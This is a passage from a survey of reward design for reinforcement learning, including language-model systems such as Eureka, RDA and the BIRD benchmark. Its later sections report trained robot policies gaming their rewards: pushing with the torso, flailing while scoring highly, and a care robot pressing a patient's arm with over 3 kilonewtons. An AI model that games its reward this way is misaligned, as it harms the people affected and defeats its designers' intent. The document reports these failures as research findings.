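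The program still needs a reward to train on, so it learns one from these comparisons. It first fits a formula that turns the indicative results into a score for the whole run, then learns rewards for individual steps that add up to that score. Yu and colleagues prove that if the score never ranks a run below one that is further from passing all the tests, training won't move the policy further from that goal. But nobody can measure that distance during training, so the program uses the fixed order of rules instead. The proof doesn't show that this order is always right.

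On the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat training on handcrafted rewards. This result compares training methods. Only a user study could show whether newcomers write good tests more easily than good rewards. Tests remove the need to balance weights, but their author has to set sensible limits and think of everything that matters. For example, a test that checks only the height of the red Lego block's bottom face would pass the flipped block. Adding a test that the block is the right way up would fix this, but the author would have to anticipate the flip.

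## Letting language models write the rewards

Most of the aids in the user studies still needed a person to choose what a reward or test would measure. Since 2023, several research groups have given that job to large language models, which can turn a written description of a task into reward code. In principle, the user needs no programming skill. But a language model's first attempt is often poor, so these systems automate the whole iterative process of reward design that experts otherwise carry out by hand.

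### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the best-known of these systems around GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It repeats four steps:

1. The language model reads a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. PPO trains a policy on each of them.
3. The benchmark's own measure of success, which serves as the task reward, scores each policy.
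4. The program returns the best reward to the language model with a summary of its training, and the model writes 16 revised versions.

One search takes five rounds, and Ma, Liang and colleagues ran five searches per task, or 400 training runs.

The summary shows how the value of each reward term changed during training. In the cabinet task, it might show that the term for closeness to the handle rose to its maximum while the term for opening the drawer stayed at 0. The language model could infer that the arm was hovering near the handle and reduce the weight on closeness. When Ma, Liang and colleagues removed this summary and gave the language model only the policies' scores, results on nine robot tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

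Each policy trains on the heuristic reward alone, and the task reward is used only to select which heuristic reward to keep. This selection is enough to remove many mistakes. A third of the students' cabinet rewards failed, and at that rate, 16 independent attempts would all fail about once in 43 million rounds. But on a harder task the failure rate may be close to 100%, and if every policy scores 0, the scores don't help in choosing a reward.

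### The comparison with 29 human rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues tested Eureka on nine tasks from Isaac Gym and 20 from Bi-DexHands, the benchmarks Lee, Hong and Agrawal later used to test HEPO. In the abstract, they report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the results section, however, they report that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the figure in the abstract seems to count ties as wins.

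Revising the rewards helped, as two rounds of 16 candidates did better than a single round of 32 on both benchmarks. Rewards written by GPT-3.5, an older model, did worse than GPT-4's but still matched or beat the human rewards on most of the Isaac Gym tasks.

On the Isaac Gym tasks, most of Eureka's rewards were also only weakly correlated with the human ones, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated with the human rewards and still led to much better policies. A designer who judges a reward by how closely it resembles an expert's could therefore reject a good one.

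### Starting from a human reward

In another test, which bears more directly on how much the designer's skill matters, Ma, Liang and colleagues replaced Eureka's first round with the benchmark's human reward on several Bi-DexHands tasks. They chose some tasks where the human reward did well compared with Eureka's and some where it did badly. On every task, the search ended with a better reward than either the human one or the one Eureka found from scratch.

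The Eureka paper concludes that the method's ability to improve a reward is largely independent of how good the reward was to begin with. It also suggests that human designers generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. The three badly weighted student rewards fit that description.

But each task had only one human reward, so the effect of the starting reward's quality can't be separated from the effect of the task. Measuring how much the designer's skill matters would require starting the search from several people's rewards for the same task. The starting rewards also came from published benchmarks, which are unlikely to contain a reversed distance term. And Eureka did better on every task when it started from a human reward than when it didn't, so the human rewards were still useful.

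### Dividing a training budget among candidates

Eureka fully trains a policy on every candidate reward, including the hopeless ones. In *ORSO*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to identify good rewards with less computation. Their lab, Improbable AI, also developed HEPO.

ORSO keeps a separate policy for each candidate reward and trains the policies in short slices, each about 1% of a full run. After each slice, it measures the policy's task return, then selects which candidate to train next. Suppose there are 16 candidates and enough computing time for five full runs. Full runs would cover only five candidates. ORSO could divide the same time into about 500 slices, give each candidate ten, and have about 340 left, mostly for the best ones.

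It is hard to know when to stop trying the other rewards, because one that leads early may level off while a slower one overtakes it. The selection rule that worked best, D³RB, estimates how much task return each candidate has lost compared with the best policy, and divides the slices so that these losses stay roughly equal. A candidate that loses 0.5 per slice therefore gets about a fifth as many slices as one that loses 0.1, but the rule never drops it completely. The rule's proof assumes that one candidate has the highest cumulative return at every stage, so it doesn't cover a candidate that starts slowly and ends up best.

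Zhang and colleagues compared ORSO with training every candidate in full, on six Isaac Gym tasks with rewards written by GPT-4. At the largest budget, equal to 15 full runs, ORSO achieved 56% higher task return. It also matched the benchmarks' human-designed rewards about as quickly as full training did on up to eight graphics processors in parallel, although these times are estimates. Even simple rules, such as usually training the current leader and occasionally picking another candidate at random, did much better than training every candidate in full.

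These savings make automated design practical on a single desktop computer. A sound task reward is still just as necessary, because ORSO uses it after every slice. Zhang and colleagues call this a key limitation because it is hard to write a task reward for a quality such as a "nice" gait.

### Replacing the score with a judge

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) describes the need for a score as a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could write a good score for a task such as driving could arguably write a good reward too. Its system instead has human evaluators watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one. The system turns these choices into Elo ratings, a method invented for chess. The winner gains points from the loser, and gains more if the win was unexpected. Evaluators also tick boxes for what they liked or disliked, and GPT-4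 uses this feedback when it revises the rewards.

REvolve also searches more widely than Eureka. It keeps several separate groups of rewards and creates new rewards by changing one term of an existing reward or combining terms from two. A new reward joins its group if its rating is at least the group's average, so the search can keep rewards that Eureka would discard. Hazra and colleagues report that REvolve's agents outperformed Eureka's in driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. However, people have to watch videos in every round.

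In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to evaluate trained policies. (This is a different team from the one behind HEPO.) Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5. It splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a term for each. After training, the model reviews footage of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the scores. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and revises both the subtasks and the code.

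In one task, a humanoid robot had to stand behind a package, maintain contact with it and push it to a target. Under an early policy, the robot pushed the package there by leaning its torso against it, so a measure of success would not have revealed the problem. The judge scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at only 0.5. RDA then multiplied the reward for pushing by the smaller of the two hands' contact readings, so pushing with only one hand would earn nothing. Over the whole search, the policy's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

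Lee, Subramanian and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. In the table, "alignment" is a rating by another model, GPT-4.1, of how well the video matched the instruction, and "success" is the benchmark's own measure.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
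|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Benchmark's authors | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, the judge made little difference. On the humanoid tasks, it made the robot follow instructions better but not succeed more often. In a test on two tasks, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, which suggests that the footage was the main cause. RDA still had trouble when one subtask's reward interfered with another's. In a basketball task, for instance, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

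*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, the racing game Gran Turismo 7. A vision-language model compared trained agents in pairs, and a person gave written feedback on each round's winner. A normal training run takes about ten days on a data-centre processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the system first uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to check each new reward against the preferences collected in earlier rounds. It then trains only the candidates that agree best. Until the end of the search, these training runs last a fifth of the normal time.

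Ma, Subramanian and colleagues compared the results with GT Sophy, an agent that has beaten top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined its reward over a long period. With little human intervention, the automated system produced an agent that the paper describes as similar in performance. Ma and colleagues report results for all ten searches, the best five and the best one. The average over all ten is the relevant figure for someone who can run only one search.

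### Better than which human rewards?

Active researchers wrote the human rewards in Eureka's comparison, so it is fair to call them expert rewards. But a benchmark only needs a reward that makes the task learnable, and the researchers may have stopped once they had one. With plain PPO, the best of the students' cabinet rewards scored 62% higher than the benchmark's, so choosing the best of twelve attempts would have beaten the benchmark's reward without a language model.

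Eureka's advantage over the human rewards comes from both writing good reward functions and scoring hundreds of attempts. Nobody gave the human designers 400 training runs and asked them to maximise the same score. The Gran Turismo comparison is more even, because its experts spent a long time improving a reward for the same purpose, and the automated system roughly matched their result. One racing game isn't enough to show that the advantage disappears against a determined expert, but it is a reason to doubt that a 52% improvement would hold against one.

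The choice of learning algorithm could favour either the human rewards or the model-written ones. Ma, Liang and colleagues used the benchmarks' PPO settings, which had been tuned for the human rewards and so favoured them. But Eureka also chose its rewards by repeatedly training with the same PPO settings, so some of its lead could come from overfitting its rewards to them. Retraining with both sets of rewards on a different algorithm would show how much. RDA's comparison did use a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, for all rewards, but RDA and Eureka had five rounds to adapt their rewards to it, while the human rewards stayed the same.

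The choice of score matters at least as much. Eureka selected its rewards using the benchmark's measure of success, and the comparison used the same measure. The human rewards often had other aims too, such as avoiding large motor commands, which this measure didn't count. For RDA's humanoid tasks, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, because the benchmark had none. The benchmark's designers had written their rewards before those instructions existed, so the alignment score of 0.25 is weak evidence about their skill. The alignment ratings also came from a vision-language model, and RDA had improved its rewards over five rounds using feedback from another model made by the same company.

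Ma, Liang and colleagues did a small user study of Eureka. They trained one humanoid to run using Eureka's best reward and another using a reward that GPT-4 had revised after a person's written comments. The second ran about 26% more slowly, at 5.58 instead of 7.53, which made it clearly worse by the benchmark's measure, but 15 of 20 people preferred it when they saw videos of both.

### Fourteen methods under the same conditions

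The papers on these systems use different language models, learners, tasks and kinds of feedback, so their results can't show which system is best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces a benchmark called BIRD to compare them. BIRD implements 14 published methods as settings of a single program, so methods that share a step run the same code for it.

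The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search ran for five rounds and trained eight policies per round, except with CARD, which trains only one at a time.

| Method | How it uses earlier rewards |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best one |
| REvolve | Changes and combines rewards from several groups |
| RF-Agent | Explores a branching tree of revisions |
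| R* | Swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers |
| CARD | Revises a single reward, and skips training if the new version ranks stored runs wrongly |
| RDA | Revises the one that a vision-language model rated highest |

REvolve did best overall, though it came second to RDA on the two humanoid tasks. Hazra and colleagues designed it to use human evaluators, but in this test a program supplied the scores, so the result reflects its search method and not human evaluation. None of the other five was consistently better than another. CARD did worse, as expected with about a tenth of the training, but by less than that difference would suggest.

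Later rounds brought diminishing returns. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that later revisions mainly adjust the weights instead of changing the structure. In a separate test with Eureka, the researchers divided 16 candidate rewards among different numbers of rounds. The division made little difference on seven of ten tasks, but on the other three, including opening a drawer, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results. Feedback therefore seems to help most when the first attempts haven't already solved the task.

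They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's expert-written one, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On the ten tabletop tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the rewards from three methods were about 0.2 away, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. With revision, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Closeness to the expert's reward also didn't predict how well the policies performed. Once a reward has roughly the right ingredients, matching the expert's more closely doesn't seem to help.

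### Thirty design choices and two simple recipes

Designers of these systems have added many features in the hope of improving them. The BIRD researchers tested 30 such choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- scoring a policy as it was at the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
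- using success at the task to rank the rewards
- letting the language model see four turns of history

With 30 tests, luck alone would make about one useless choice look helpful, so most of these four probably do help. Some of the other 26 may also help, but by too little to detect with nine tasks. The choices with no detected benefit include some that sound promising, such as giving the language model the environment's source code or tips on reward engineering.

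The researchers then looked for a better combination. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four tasks. The final one, ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.32. It adds five features to RDA:

- The language model describes its design before writing the code.
- Each policy is scored at its peak, as in the first of the four helpful choices.
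- The judge gives a finer-grained score.
- The judge sees data on the robot's state as well as video frames.
- The current reward stays in place until another one beats it.

A second recipe, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by a score from the benchmark instead of the judge's rating.

ERA-S ranked first over all 21 tasks and ERA-U second. Picking the best of 24 configurations tends to exaggerate its advantage on the tasks used to pick it, but the order stayed the same when the researchers excluded those tasks. One of the published methods still had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks that remained after leaving out one that every method solved. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents the two recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices works well, and the researchers expect further search to find better ones.

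All of these experiments used one language model to write the rewards, and the researchers didn't test whether the same choices would help another model. The tasks are also public, so their rewards may have been in the model's training data.

### High scores for flailing and scratching too hard

The BIRD researchers also checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of them rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They gave each clip up to five points for completion (how fully the robot did the task) and most clips up to five more for naturalness (how closely it behaved as they expected). The table compares their completion ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the benchmarks' scores.

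| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, tabletop | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo, simple robots | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax, care for a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench, walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On the care tasks, the raters were too generous because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. On the humanoid tasks, the score was too generous. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly instead of walking. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards.

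The most alarming case was a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, which includes terms for contact force, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark also has a separate reward meant to reflect human preferences, and the robot scored low on it.

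The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, which suggests that people agree less about how a robot should move than about whether it finished the task. But only 24 clips had completion ratings from both raters, and only 17 had naturalness ratings from both. Rough 95% intervals are 0.6 to 0.9 for completion and 0.1 to 0.8 for naturalness, so the difference could be due to chance. Both raters had co-written the paper and knew what the study was for. These problems cast little doubt on the finding that the humanoids flailed as they walked, since 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

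Vision-language judges can be unreliable on policies that score well. Claude Opus 5's ratings of such policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. ERA-U and RDA use a vision-language judge to choose the best reward, so their choices may become less reliable as the policies improve. Giving the judge measurements such as speed and force should help, because a video can't show how hard the robot is pressing.

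### The work left for people

Language models already seem to avoid the most basic coding mistakes, at least on familiar tasks. While developing ERA-U, the BIRD researchers checked whether each new reward scored an expert's run higher than a random one, and all of the roughly 600 rewards passed. By contrast, several of the students and Lunar Lander practitioners got a sign wrong. The check can't detect subtler faults, such as a slightly too large bonus for hovering. The search can discard many rewards with such faults by training on each reward and scoring the result.

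Someone still has to describe the task, including how the robot should do it, because "push the package to the target" allows leaning, kicking and throwing. The language model also needs a list of what the system can measure. For Gran Turismo, this was a list of variables with names and comments, and Ma, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they put effort into making these clear. The BIRD researchers found that some of their own task descriptions were inaccurate. In most of these experiments, the descriptions came from researchers or from the benchmarks, so the results don't show how well a system would work with a description written by someone who has never trained a robot.

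Someone also has to choose the score used to rank rewards. In BIRD's comparison, Eureka, REvolve and the other score-based methods used the benchmark's success signal on the ten Meta-World tasks. On the other 11 tasks, they used the dense reward that came with the benchmark. So on about half the tasks, the search for a new reward relied on one that an expert had already written. On a new task, the user would have to write that score or rely on a judge.

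Judging the behaviour depends more on knowing the task than on knowing reinforcement learning. If the system displayed the force, a nurse would probably notice an unpleasant way of scratching sooner than a robotics researcher would. Neither could watch several runs of each of the 40 policies that a typical BIRD search trains, so they would have to choose which ones to check. The high-scoring policies seem the best place to start, because the vision-language judge was least accurate on them and the search is most likely to keep them. The BIRD researchers expect the gap between score and natural behaviour to widen as language models get better at writing rewards. Pan and colleagues similarly found that more capable agents often did worse by the true reward.
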